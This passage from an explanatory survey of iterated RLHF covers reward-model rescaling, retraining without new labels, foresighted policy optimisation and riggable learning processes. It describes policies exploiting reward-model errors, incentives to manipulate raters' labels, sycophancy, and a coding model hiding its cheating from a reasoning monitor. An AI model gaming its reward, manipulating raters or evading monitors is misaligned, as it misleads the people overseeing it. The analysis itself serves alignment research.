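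A change of scale also disrupts any fixed cut-off. Suppose a developer shows users only answers that score above 2, and then replaces the reward model. If the new model doubles every score, answers that used to score above 1 will pass. If it lowers every score by 1.5, only answers that used to score above 3.5 will pass.

| Answer | Old version | New version, scores doubled | New version, scores 1.5 lower |
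|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.7 |
| B | 1.2 | 2.4 | −0.3 |
| C | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| D | 2.4 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| E | 3.1 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Number above 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

All three columns have the same answers in the same order, but the number of answers users see changes from two to four or to none. Combining reward models by taking the lowest score has a related problem, because if one version's scores are all 3 points lower than the others', its score will be the one used in nearly every case.

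A score of zero can also act as a cut-off. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after its initial training, reduces the reward of overlong answers only when their raw score is positive. An overlong answer that scores 1 is therefore penalised. If developers switched to a reward model that scored everything 2 points lower, the same answer would score −1 and receive no length penalty, even though both models rank every pair of answers the same way.

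One way to compare scores from two versions of a reward model is to score a fixed set of reference answers with both. If the old model gives these answers an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a cut-off of 2 is one standard deviation above the average. If the new model gives them an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the equivalent cut-off is 4. The reference answers have to stay the same because rescaling the scores using each new policy's answers would always set the average to zero, hiding any real improvement. Rescaling also can't make the two versions comparable if they rank the answers differently.

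### Updating without new labels

Collecting new comparisons in every round takes time and money, so researchers have looked for ways to update a reward model without them. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the original comparisons but reweight them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, present SAVE, in which the reward model grades the policy's new answers and then trains on its own grades. Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, present CoRe, which trains a reward model for video generation alongside the generator.

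| Study | Does the reward model train on the policy's new outputs? | Source of the labels | New human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | Yes, in every round | A gold reward model | None, but people could take the gold model's place |
| Ackermann and colleagues | No | The original comparisons | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, at every training step | The reward model's own scores | None |
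| Su and colleagues | Yes, before every generator update | Existing preferences between real videos, and a rule that ranks preferred real videos above generated ones | None |

### Reweighting the original comparisons

Off-policy corrected reward modelling gives more weight to comparisons of answers that the current policy is likely to write. The weight of each pair is

w = [π_now(chosen) × π_now(rejected)] / [π_start(chosen) × π_start(rejected)]

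If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write the chosen answer and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the pair gets a weight of 3 × 2 = 6. If it is half as likely to write one and a fifth as likely to write the other, the weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The reward model then trains on the old labels, with each pair's penalty multiplied by its weight.

Retraining the reward model can help because the model may be too simple to match people's preferences everywhere. It then fits best where it has the most data, so even unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers wouldn't make it fit best for the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues show this effect in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with only four hidden units. Ordinary training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, while reweighting the data and retraining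 the reward model brought the policy close to the best solution in three stages.

Reweighting can't add information about answers that are missing from the data, and large weights make the result depend on a few comparisons. The researchers' bound on the reward model's extra error includes a term proportional to W/√N, where W is the largest weight and N is the number of comparisons. If the largest weight doubles, keeping this term the same requires four times as many comparisons.

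In the language experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled about 278,000 pairs of answers. The researchers retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and measured how often the gold model rated the policy's summaries of online posts above reference summaries. With a 1-billion-parameter policy and three seeds, the policy's summaries won 62.9% of the time under ordinary RLHF, 71.4% with two stages of the new method and 73.6% with three. When the language model GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, three stages raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

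The reweighting may explain only a small part of this gain. To keep the weights from varying too much, the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 6 into 1.002 and a weight of one million into 1.014. The weights for whole answers can be far larger than a million, but they still stay fairly close to 1 after this adjustment.

After each stage, the method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a comparison with one seed per method, this change alone, with the old reward model, raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Moving the penalty's reference point therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and the difference between 67.5% and 68.6% could easily be chance. Weakening the original penalty also helped, but less than the full method did.

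This approach worked even though Wolf and colleagues found that a policy shouldn't continue from its latest version, but the conditions were very different. Ackermann and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of comparisons, while Wolf and colleagues had 1,000 per round. Ackermann and colleagues also used a β of 0.05 instead of 0.0001, though the two reward scales may differ. Their policy had probably not overoptimised badly when each new stage began.

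Retraining the reward model after every 100,000 samples gave better results than retraining it after every 50,000 or 25,000. The researchers suggest that frequent retraining did worse because it resets the network that predicts the expected score, so that network's predictions are poor just after each update.

### Training a reward model on its own grades

SAVE gives the reward model a second output, which predicts the policy's average score on a given prompt. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 answers and the reward model scores them. Training then raises the scores that are above the predicted average and lowers those below it. The policy trains on the updated scores, and the process repeats with new answers.

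Early in training, SAVE ignores answers within about 1.1 points of the predicted average, because their grades are the least certain. This margin shrinks to zero halfway through the 320 steps, after which SAVE uses every answer.

Wang and colleagues use an example to explain why they don't simply compare the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. Asked for the topic of a passage, the policy gave two correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which scored 7.469 and 7.719. Treating them as a winner and a loser would teach the reward model to prefer one wording, whereas SAVE puts both on the same side of the predicted average, 5.375.

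When a 4-billion-parameter policy wrote the answers, SAVE raised the average accuracy of a public 3-billion-parameter reward model from 76.0% to 77.3%. The average covers six benchmarks that measure how often a reward model identifies the better answer. Further training on existing comparisons gave 76.4%, and SAVE with a frozen policy gave 76.5%. The results support using answers from a changing policy, but the differences are small. Changing only the reinforcement-learning algorithm moved SAVE's average between 76.5% and 77.3%.

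Training a reward model on its own scores can also make it less accurate. When the researchers replaced the predicted average with the actual average of the 16 scores, accuracy fell to 68.6%. Even when all 16 answers are good, some score below their actual average, so training may have pushed the scores of equally good answers apart.

Wang and colleagues argue that a policy in training is a good source of data because it finds answers on which the reward model is wrong. They assume in their proof that policy training increases the reward model's errors, which is plausible given the work on overoptimisation. But finding such an answer doesn't provide its correct label. If the reward model scores a bad answer well above average, SAVE treats it as good, so retraining can reinforce the error.

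The benchmarks can't rule out exploitation, because they test the reward model on fixed sets of answers, not on those the trained policy has learned to exploit. The policy's own results are more relevant. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult instructions judged here by GPT-4.1 mini, the 4-billion-parameter policy had a win rate of 31.9% before this training. Training with the fixed reward model lowered it to 30.2%, whereas training alongside SAVE raised it to 33.5%.

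A fresh policy trained on the finished SAVE reward model reached 33.9%. Across three measures and two policy sizes, fresh policies beat those trained alongside SAVE in five of six comparisons. This fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that a restart helps, since the fresh policies never trained on the earlier, less accurate versions of the reward model.

### Retraining alongside a video generator

CoRe deals with a case where exploitation is unusually fast. A video generator starts from noise and removes it step by step, working on a compressed representation of the video. The reward model scores this representation directly, which avoids producing the full video but lets training exploit the reward model's weaknesses more directly. When Su and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter generator against a fixed reward model with no other constraint, the videos began to blur after about 15 updates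 and had collapsed by the hundredth.

CoRe updates the reward model's final layers ten times before each generator update. It trains these layers to score a preferred real video above both a less-preferred real video and a newly generated one. Without the comparison between real videos, the reward model could learn only to tell real videos from generated ones. CoRe assumes that each generated video is worse than the preferred real one without anyone judging it, and this assumption becomes less accurate as the generator improves.

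Frequent retraining alone did not stop the policy from exploiting the reward model. In one run, the share of videos with noticeable motion rose from 68% to 90% by step 300, then fell to 19% by step 750. The generator had learned to produce nearly still videos, which score well on measures of consistency between frames.

A fixed score target contributed to this failure. Training pushed the generator towards a score of 0.9, but the retrained reward model scored both real and generated videos at about 0.55. The generator could never reach the target, so the reward kept pushing it at every step. CoRe instead uses a relative target, the score of a real video for the same prompt, and the reward stops pushing once the generated video matches that score. After 100 more steps from the same checkpoint, 57% of videos had motion with the fixed target, compared with 69% with the relative target.

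The full method also keeps the generator's internal features close to those of the matching real video. Su and colleagues report that it averages 84.05 on six quality measures after 600 steps, compared with 81.38 for the original generator. But their appendix lists two runs of the full method at the same step whose six scores average about 81.0 and 81.4, no better than the original. The evidence that a relative target slows the drift towards still videos is therefore stronger than the evidence that CoRe improves quality. The full method's results also stop at step 600, before the step at which the fixed-target run had reached 19%.

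### Small models and simulated judges

None of these four studies collected new human comparisons for its updates. A gold reward model scores the same response the same way every time, whereas people disagree with one another and change their minds. A retrained reward model also appears to improve in these experiments if it copies the gold model's mistakes more closely.

The language policies ranged from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on single answers to prompts. In a conversation, the reward model's input also includes the policy's earlier replies, which may already contain exploited patterns. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested conversations with simulated patients, each with up to four replies. The policy exploited the same patterns as in single-reply training.

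Large developers use repeated rounds. Wolf and colleagues trace the method to a 2022 paper from Anthropic, which adopted it partly because reward models had been trained on too few high-quality answers to score them reliably. Ackermann and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 3 also went through several rounds of training. Neither account covers how much each round reduced exploitation or how successive reward models' scores compared on the same answers.

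## Can a policy steer the reward model that is retrained on its outputs?

A policy always affects the reward model that developers retrain on its outputs, because those outputs determine which of the reward model's mistakes new comparisons can correct. Ordinary iterated RLHF doesn't reward the policy for making the next reward model give higher scores, because each round of policy training treats the current reward model as fixed.

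Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that exploitation survives retraining because policy training ignores the policy's effect on the retrained reward model, and they propose including it. This helps if the labels are right whatever the policy does, but if the policy can change the labels, it gives the policy an incentive to manipulate them.

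### Two parts of the gradient

Gauthier and colleagues describe iterated RLHF as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy leads by committing to a way of answering, and the reward model follows by fitting the answers that the policy now writes. If θ stands for the policy's weights and φ*(θ) for the weights of the reward model fitted to that policy's answers, the quantity to maximise is

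F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ))

where J is the average reward minus the KL penalty. The policy's weights appear twice in this formula because they affect both the answers and the reward model that scores them. The gradient, which is the direction of change that raises F fastest, therefore has two parts:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

The first part is the usual policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second, the parameter-steering term, multiplies the effect of the reward model's weights on the average reward by the effect of the policy on those weights. Ordinary iterated RLHF uses only the first part and retrains the reward model in a separate step.

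Measuring dφ*/dθ directly would mean retraining the reward model after every small change to the policy. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, avoid this by estimating how a fitted model's weights would shift if one training example counted slightly more. For an answer y to a prompt x, the influence is

I(x, y) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x, y)

Here ℓ is the reward model's error on the answer, and −∇ℓ is the change in weights that reduces this error fastest. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the total error rises as the weights move away from their fitted values. Dividing by H means that one example barely changes a weight that the other data constrain tightly, but can greatly change one that they constrain loosely.

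With this tool, Gauthier and colleagues show that the steering term amounts to a bonus on each answer's reward:

effective reward = r(x, y) + ⟨ḡ, I(x, y)⟩

The reward model's score is r, and ḡ is the change in the model's weights that would most quickly raise the average score of the policy's answers. The angle brackets measure how closely the two changes align. An answer gets a positive bonus if training the reward model on it would raise the policy's average score, and a negative bonus if training on it would lower that score.

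### What foresight changes

To see why this could help, suppose a reward model is too simple to distinguish two kinds of explanation of a hospital letter. One kind has a true value of 6, and the other, which leaves out the dosage, has a true value of 4. If the policy writes both equally often, the reward model can do no better than score both at 5.

Ordinary training then does not favour the better kind of explanation, and the KL penalty may push the policy towards the worse kind if the starting policy wrote it more often. Once the policy writes only the worse kind, retraining lowers that kind's score to 4. The effective reward penalises the worse kind for this drop before the policy has switched to it.

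The same reasoning applies to any reward model that minimises squared error and can shift all its scores by a constant. Its average error on the answers it was fitted to must be zero, because if the scores were 1 point too high on average, subtracting 1 from all of them would reduce the squared error. The policy's average score after retraining therefore equals the average true value of its answers, even if many individual scores are wrong, so a policy that maximises this average score also maximises average true value.

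This argument assumes that the labels are correct and that the reward model has reached its best fit. It doesn't apply exactly to Bradley-Terry comparisons, because they determine only the differences between scores.

### Correcting the reward before the next update

Gauthier and colleagues call their method foresighted policy optimisation, or FPO. It adds the bonus to the reward with an adjustable weight. The exact bonus is impractical for a large reward model because H has a row and a column for every weight, so they make three approximations. They leave out H, they use the reward model's current weights instead of its best-fitting ones, and they count only the effect of training on the answer's own score. For a reward model trained on squared error, this leaves

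correction = −(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

U is the answer's true value, so r − U is the amount by which the reward model overrates it. The squared gradient, ‖∇r‖², measures how far one training step on the answer would move its score. With a weight of 0.5, the correction reverses the order of these two invented outputs:

| Output | Score r | True value U | Squared gradient | 0.5 × correction | Corrected score |
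|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 2 | −3 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Ordinary training favours A, and the corrected rule favours B. A's corrected score equals its true value only because the weight times the squared gradient, 0.5 × 2, is 1. If the squared gradient were 0.5, A would score 7.25 and still beat B. If it were 4, A would score 2, which is below its true value. The weight therefore needs tuning. Gauthier and colleagues used 0.005 in a simulation and 10 or 350 with a language model.

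FPO's correction is proportional to the change that retraining would make to an answer's score, so FPO in effect applies the reward model's next correction before the policy trains on the error. One training step on an answer changes its score by about −η(r − U)‖∇r‖², where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.1, a step on A would lower its score from 8 to 7.4.

However, the formula requires U, and developers who knew the true value of every answer could simply use that as the reward. Gauthier and colleagues therefore also propose a "lookahead" version that estimates the error from the last two versions of the reward model. In its simplest form, the correction is the answer's latest score minus its previous score. If the last update lowered an answer from 8.6 to 8, the correction is −0.6, on the assumption that the answer is still overrated. But if an update lowered A from 8 to its true value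 of 5, the correction would be −3 even though A was no longer overrated.

### Tests in a simulation and a language model

In the simulation, each output was a point in a ten-dimensional space. The true value was 10 at its peak and fell off in every direction. The reward model was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 training steps, and the reward model then trained on the 50 most recent outputs, five of them new.

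Ordinary training first moved the policy towards the best point and then away from it. With the correction, which had access to the true values, the policy ended close to the best point. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern over five random seeds. They call the failure "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and repeated retraining doesn't bring it back to what people want.

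In the language test, the policy was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Training ran for 500 rounds with one prompt each. In each round, the policy wrote eight answers of up to 32 tokens, and training made the highest-scoring one more probable. The reward model then learned from a comparison between that answer and one from a frozen copy of Llama, which also supplied the "true" preferences.

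Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then judged the trained policies' answers to the 817 prompts in TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
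| FPO with true preferences against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The lookahead result matters most in practice, since developers can't consult true preferences for every answer, but it is weak. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the win rate from 54.6% to 52.5%. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a test only for whether lookahead FPO is better, and testing for a difference in either direction raises it to about 0.057. Each method was also trained only once, so a different random seed might change their ranking.

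The lookahead estimate had the right sign for 92.7% of the answers that Gauthier and colleagues checked. Its benefit may therefore be small more because of the size of the corrections than because of their direction.

FPO with true preferences has a clearer advantage, but the "true" values are a frozen Llama's scores for how predictable an answer's words are. A correction based on these scores pulls the policy towards text that the original model would probably write, so it may work partly like a stronger KL penalty. The comparisons also leave out the original Llama, so they don't show whether FPO made the policy more truthful or only limited the damage from training.

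Caution may also explain some of the wins. The judge had instructions to punish confident falsehoods, and the policy trained with true preferences sometimes declined to answer easy questions. When asked to complete the name of a Gulf state, "the United what?", it replied that it had no information about such a country. All three policies scored about 49% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so they showed no sign of a broader loss of ability.

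### When retraining doesn't correct an overrated output

If the labels are correct, training the reward model on an overrated output lowers the score it gives that output, as the formula for a training step shows. Yet in explaining alignment collapse, Gauthier and colleagues write that retraining on exploitative outputs reinforces the errors behind them. Their appendix gives a more convincing account, in which the reward model does correct the error, but only after the policy has begun to move towards other outputs that the reward model overrates.

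That account does not yet explain why the reward model keeps having errors for the policy to find. Gauthier and colleagues investigated this by varying the simulation under ordinary training, without the correction.

| Units per hidden layer | Outputs kept for retraining | Result of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Latest 50 | Stays far from the best point |
| 256 | Latest 50 | Collapse largely disappears |
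| 32 | Latest 1 or 500 | No reliable improvement over 50 |
| 32 | All outputs so far | Approaches the best point |

Retraining can therefore fail to correct a reward model because the model is too simple or because it forgets. In the earlier example of explanations that grew too long, suppose quality peaks at 150 words and the reward model's score can only rise or fall steadily with length. The model favours longer explanations after training on short ones and shorter explanations after training on long ones, so the policy swings back and forth. Every label is correct, but the reward model cannot represent a peak. A more flexible model would have a similar problem if it had forgotten the short explanations by the time it was trained on the long ones.

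The memory may have to include outputs from many rounds earlier. At five new outputs per round, even a memory of 500 outputs covers only the last 100 of the 4,000 rounds.

Gauthier and colleagues also analyse a reward model that is a weighted sum of the output's coordinates. They prove that, in an idealised version of the loop, the policy's outputs never leave the line set by the reward model's initial weights. Retraining changes only how far along this line the policy goes, and the policy settles past the best point on the line. More rounds of accurate feedback can't help, because this reward model never learns that another direction would be better.

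In the simulation, a larger reward model or a complete history achieved much of what FPO did, without using true values in policy training. This fits the evidence that retraining usually helps, especially on pooled comparisons. It also suggests that FPO's benefit may be smaller when the whole reward model is trained. The language experiment trained only the final layer, and such limited capacity makes collapse more likely.

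The mathematics also assumes that the reward model's error has a single lowest point and curves upwards in every direction around it. Gauthier and colleagues tested this assumption at 81 moments in the simulation, and it failed every time. Even so, leaving out H changed the direction of the correction very little. The average cosine similarity between the corrections with and without H was 0.956, where 1 means the same direction.

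This check is less informative about the decision to count only how training on an answer changes that answer's own score. In the simulation, the policy's outputs at any moment lie close together, so training on one changes all their scores similarly. But a language model answers many kinds of prompt, and training on an answer about dosage might raise or lower the scores of answers on other topics.

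### When the policy can choose its feedback

In the simulation, the true value of each output did not depend on what the policy had done before. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study what can happen when a policy's actions affect what it learns about its goal. Their policy learns its reward function while acting, and its success depends on the function it has learned by the end. They call the rule that turns a history of actions and observations into probabilities for different reward functions a learning process.

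A learning process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the world. The policy's actions can then reveal those facts but can't change which reward function is correct. Otherwise, the process is influenceable.

A learning process is unriggable if, after any history, nothing the policy does next can change the average of the reward functions it might learn, weighted by their probabilities. Otherwise, the process is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

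Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child adopts the answer of whichever parent they ask. Banking is the easier goal. A child who has learned to value banking gets a reward of 10 from banking, while a child who has learned to value medicine gets a reward of 1 from medicine.

| What the child knows beforehand | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
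|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the answer is unknown | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the parents' answers are independent, the child can't make banking more likely by choosing which parent to ask, but that choice still decides the career whenever the parents disagree. In the riggable case, the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

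An influenceable process can go badly wrong even if it is unriggable. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the program can reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. White and black remain equally likely to be the rewarded side, so the process is unriggable. But the program does best by reversing the reward and losing on purpose, because losing is much easier than winning.

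The main theorem is that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A policy does this when another policy is sure to do better according to every reward function the process could produce. For example, suppose the agent loses 1 point for asking the mother.

| Choice | Reward function learned | Value by the banker's reward function | Value by the doctor's reward function |
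|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | Banker | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | Doctor | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father scores 1 point higher under either reward function. The child still asks the mother, because the child then scores 9 under the banker's reward function instead of 1 under the doctor's. The child gives up a point to end up with a goal that is easier to satisfy.

Iterated RLHF is usually riggable in this formal sense, even with honest labels. The policy's outputs determine which comparisons people make, and a reward model with limited capacity or data will learn different rewards from different comparisons. Ordinary training gives the policy no incentive to exploit this, because it optimises the current reward model's score, but optimising the score the policy will get after the reward model is retrained does create that incentive.

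### Counterfactual feedback and its cost

Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on feedback that the policy can't affect. They compare three instructions for a machine that must maximise a reward written on paper in an envelope. If the reward is the one someone wrote an hour ago, the machine can't change it. If it is whatever is written on the paper in an hour, the machine can write it itself. If it is whatever would have been written had nobody switched the machine on, the machine gains nothing by writing on the paper.

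The general version replaces the condition "had nobody switched the machine on" with a default policy. For each possible world, developers work out what feedback the default policy would have received, and that feedback defines the reward function. The real policy can still gather evidence about which world it is in, but its actions don't change the reward function assigned to any world.

The test used a simulated robot on a grid of 12 squares. Money worth 10 to a banker lay one step north of the robot, and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor lay one step south. The father stood one step west and the mother two steps east, and each move reduced the reward by 0.1. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as correct.

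| Parents' answers | What the ordinary learner does | Ordinary learner's correct reward | Counterfactual learner's correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and unknown | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same but unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

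In the first row, the robot already knows what the mother will say but has to hear it before the banker's reward function applies. In the second row, it also knows the answer but avoids asking the question. Until it asks, it values the money at half of 10, or 4.9 after the penalty for a move. If it asked, the doctor's reward function would apply and it could gain at most 1 point.

The comparison favours the counterfactual learner because the default policy also defines the correct answer. If the default policy asked the father, his answer would count as correct. Counterfactual learning stops the policy from choosing its feedback, but developers still have to decide whose feedback should count.

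Developers also have to define the learning process in advance. Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. If a policy learns its reward by asking a parent, for example, making the process uninfluenceable may even require precise definitions of "asking" and "parent" before the policy starts. Fixing the process in advance conflicts with the purpose of iterated RLHF, where developers keep collecting feedback because they can't predict which mistakes the policy will make.

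A strictly counterfactual reward model might use only comparisons that people would have made if the policy had never been trained. A reward model fitted once, before the policy is trained, comes close to this, but policies overoptimise fixed reward models.

A partial alternative would be to have people who haven't used the assistant compare its latest outputs. The reward model would then learn about current outputs from judges whose views the assistant has had less opportunity to change. An answer could still mislead the person judging it. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether there are learning processes that are almost unriggable but easier for people to modify.

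### Foresight depends on the labels

Gauthier and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues both consider a policy that is judged by the reward it has after learning. This makes the policy self-correcting in Gauthier and colleagues' account, but Armstrong and colleagues find that it can make the policy manipulative. The difference arises mainly because retraining moves the reward model towards a fixed true value in the first case, while the policy's actions help determine the feedback in the second.

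The FPO correction itself can act in either direction. One example compares a plain explanation of a hospital letter with a confident one that leaves out a warning, again with a weight of 0.5 and a squared gradient of 2.

| Explanation | Current score | True value | Corrected with true labels | Label if the tone misleads people | Corrected with misled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
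| Confident | 7 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

With true labels, the correction lowers the confident explanation's score from 7 to 4, and the plain one wins. If the confident tone leads people to value that explanation at 8, the correction raises its score and widens its lead from 1 point to 2. Ordinary training would also have favoured the confident explanation, but less strongly. The correction is based on what the next reward model is expected to learn, including any errors.

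A policy that could change people's views over time would have a further incentive to give answers that score poorly now but make people more generous raters later. Gauthier and colleagues touch on this risk when they describe sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model into overrating it. This seems to conflict with their claim that foresight makes a policy self-correcting, unless that claim applies only where the labels remain correct.

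FPO is therefore safer when the values in its correction come from a source the policy can't affect, such as an answer key or measured patient outcomes. If developers have such a source for every answer, they could often train on it directly. The case for FPO is strongest when they have reliable labels for only some answers. Gauthier and colleagues didn't test this situation, since their correction used true preferences for either every candidate answer or none.

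### Settling on shared shortcuts

A policy and its reward model can also fail together even if the policy does not plan ahead. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of research on how models exploit their rewards, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that the two may adapt to each other in ways that preserve their shared blind spots.

A policy can steer the reward model retrained on its outputs because comparisons teach the reward model only about differences between those outputs. If nearly all of a policy's explanations of a drug leave out its side effects, most comparisons are between two explanations with the same omission, and people's choices between them provide no information about it. The retrained reward model doesn't learn to penalise the omission, so the policy isn't trained to stop making it. The reward model may still predict people's choices between current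 explanations very well, which makes the retraining appear to be working.

The survey's evidence for this warning is mostly indirect. One study it cites, the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, found incomplete correction rather than a policy and a reward model settling on the same error.

The survey also describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a coding model's written reasoning to catch it cheating on tasks. When the monitor's verdicts became part of the training signal, the coding model learned to cheat without revealing its intent in the reasoning. This is stronger evidence that a policy adapts to its judge, but it doesn't depend on the judge adapting in turn.

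Shared shortcuts seem more likely when another AI model supplies the preferences. According to the survey, the reward then inherits that model's blind spots and biases. Retraining on more of that model's labels can't remove an error the labels contain.

If this account is right, a shared error should persist from round to round, whereas Gauthier and colleagues' appendix describes a policy that keeps moving on to new errors. Both patterns can occur together, because retraining removes only the errors that people notice.

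Comparing the policy's answers with answers from another source can expose some of these. In Gauthier and colleagues' language experiment, one answer in every comparison came from the frozen Llama, so a habit that only the trained policy acquired would still show up as a difference between the two answers. But the label would count against the habit only if the judge recognised it as a fault.

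## What happens when the new preferences differ from the old ones?

When new comparisons contradict old ones, a reward model trained on all of them learns a compromise. If the old comparisons outnumber the new ones, that compromise can still favour what people used to want. Training only on the new comparisons avoids this, but the reward model may then lose older preferences that still hold. How much weight the old comparisons should get depends on why they disagree with the new ones.

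### Four reasons for disagreement

Suppose the first comparisons of hospital-letter explanations favoured detailed ones and the latest comparisons favour short ones. At least four things could have happened.

- Different people made the comparisons. Nurses judged the first batch and patients the second, and neither group has changed its mind.
- The instructions changed. Developers first asked which explanation was more complete and later asked which was easier to follow. The same person could give different answers to these two questions on the same day.
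- People changed their minds. After a few months of using the explanations at home, patients found that they only needed the main points.
- The assistant changed people's minds. It wrote short, soothing explanations, and patients who read them every week came to find details alarming.

| Reason | How to check | Suitable update |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | Have both groups judge the same pairs | Weight the groups to match the assistant's users, or score for each group separately |
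| Different instructions | Have the same people judge under both sets of instructions | Choose one set and relabel the old pairs, or train a separate score for each question |
| A real change of mind | Ask the earlier judges again | Give newer comparisons more weight on the matters that changed |
| A change the assistant caused | Compare its users with similar people who haven't used it | Decide whether the change is welcome before training on it |

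The last row is the hardest to act on. Patients may have learned from the assistant what matters in a letter, which would make their new preferences better informed, or they may have learned to avoid bad news.

### Telling a change of mind from noise

People also contradict themselves without any lasting change in preference. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answers to the repeated comparisons 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

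A person with fixed preferences could produce figures like these. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone whose scores for two options differ by 2.2 picks the lower-scoring option 10% of the time, however often researchers ask.

Other results do suggest that preferences change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Constant noise would cause some disagreement, but it wouldn't grow over time. Some people appeared to simplify their decisions by weighing fewer facts about the patients, while others' changes looked random. People may adopt a simpler rule after reflection or out of boredom, and it isn't possible to tell which from their choices alone.

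Developers could repeat comparisons in the same way, both within a session and months later. If people reverse 10% of their answers within a session and 11% after three months, an update has little real change to capture. If they reverse 30% after three months, their preferences have probably changed.

### What pooling does to the score

Suppose developers have 8,000 old comparisons, of which 70% favour the detailed explanation, A, over the short one, B. Of 2,000 new comparisons, only 20% favour A. If a share p of comparisons favours A, the Bradley-Terry model fits them by setting A's score minus B's to log(p / (1 − p)).

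| Training data | Comparisons favouring A | Share | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old only | 5,600 of 8,000 | 70% | +0.85 |
| New only | 400 of 2,000 | 20% | −1.39 |
| Pooled | 6,000 of 10,000 | 60% | +0.41 |

The model trained on the pool still favours A, although people now pick B four times out of five. A policy trained with this model will keep writing detailed explanations. Developers would need more than 5,333 new comparisons, with 20% still choosing A, before the pooled model favoured B.

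An ordinary accuracy test could miss that the pooled model is out of date. On comparisons held back at random from the pool, a model that favours A is right 60% of the time, and one that favours B only 40%. Developers have to test the model on new comparisons alone to see the problem.

Wolf and colleagues' experiments, in which pooling worked best, couldn't reveal this problem because their gold reward model never changed its preferences.

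### When people disagree with one another

Pooling can also mislead when nobody has changed their mind. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that a model trained on many people's choices does not necessarily rank answers by how much those people value them on average.

For example, suppose two patients prefer A by 1.5 points and a third prefers B by 6 points because A's wording frightens her. On average, B is better by 1 point. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two pick A about 82% of the time and the third almost never does. Together they pick A about 55% of the time, so the reward model scores A higher by 0.18. Once a person picks B nearly every time, a stronger preference barely changes her choices.

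To address this, the paper records how long each choice takes. It uses a model from psychology in which evidence builds up until the person decides, and a stronger preference leads to a faster decision. Long explanations would make these times harder to interpret because they take longer to read, although an extended version of the model accounts for the time people spend taking in the options.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes another approach, which avoids retraining by giving the reward model examples of a person's choices as input. The model infers the person's preferences from these examples. The paper argues from theory that response times are what make it possible to infer unfamiliar preferences correctly. This approach suits cases where people disagree, because no single score has to fit everyone.

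### Giving newer comparisons more weight

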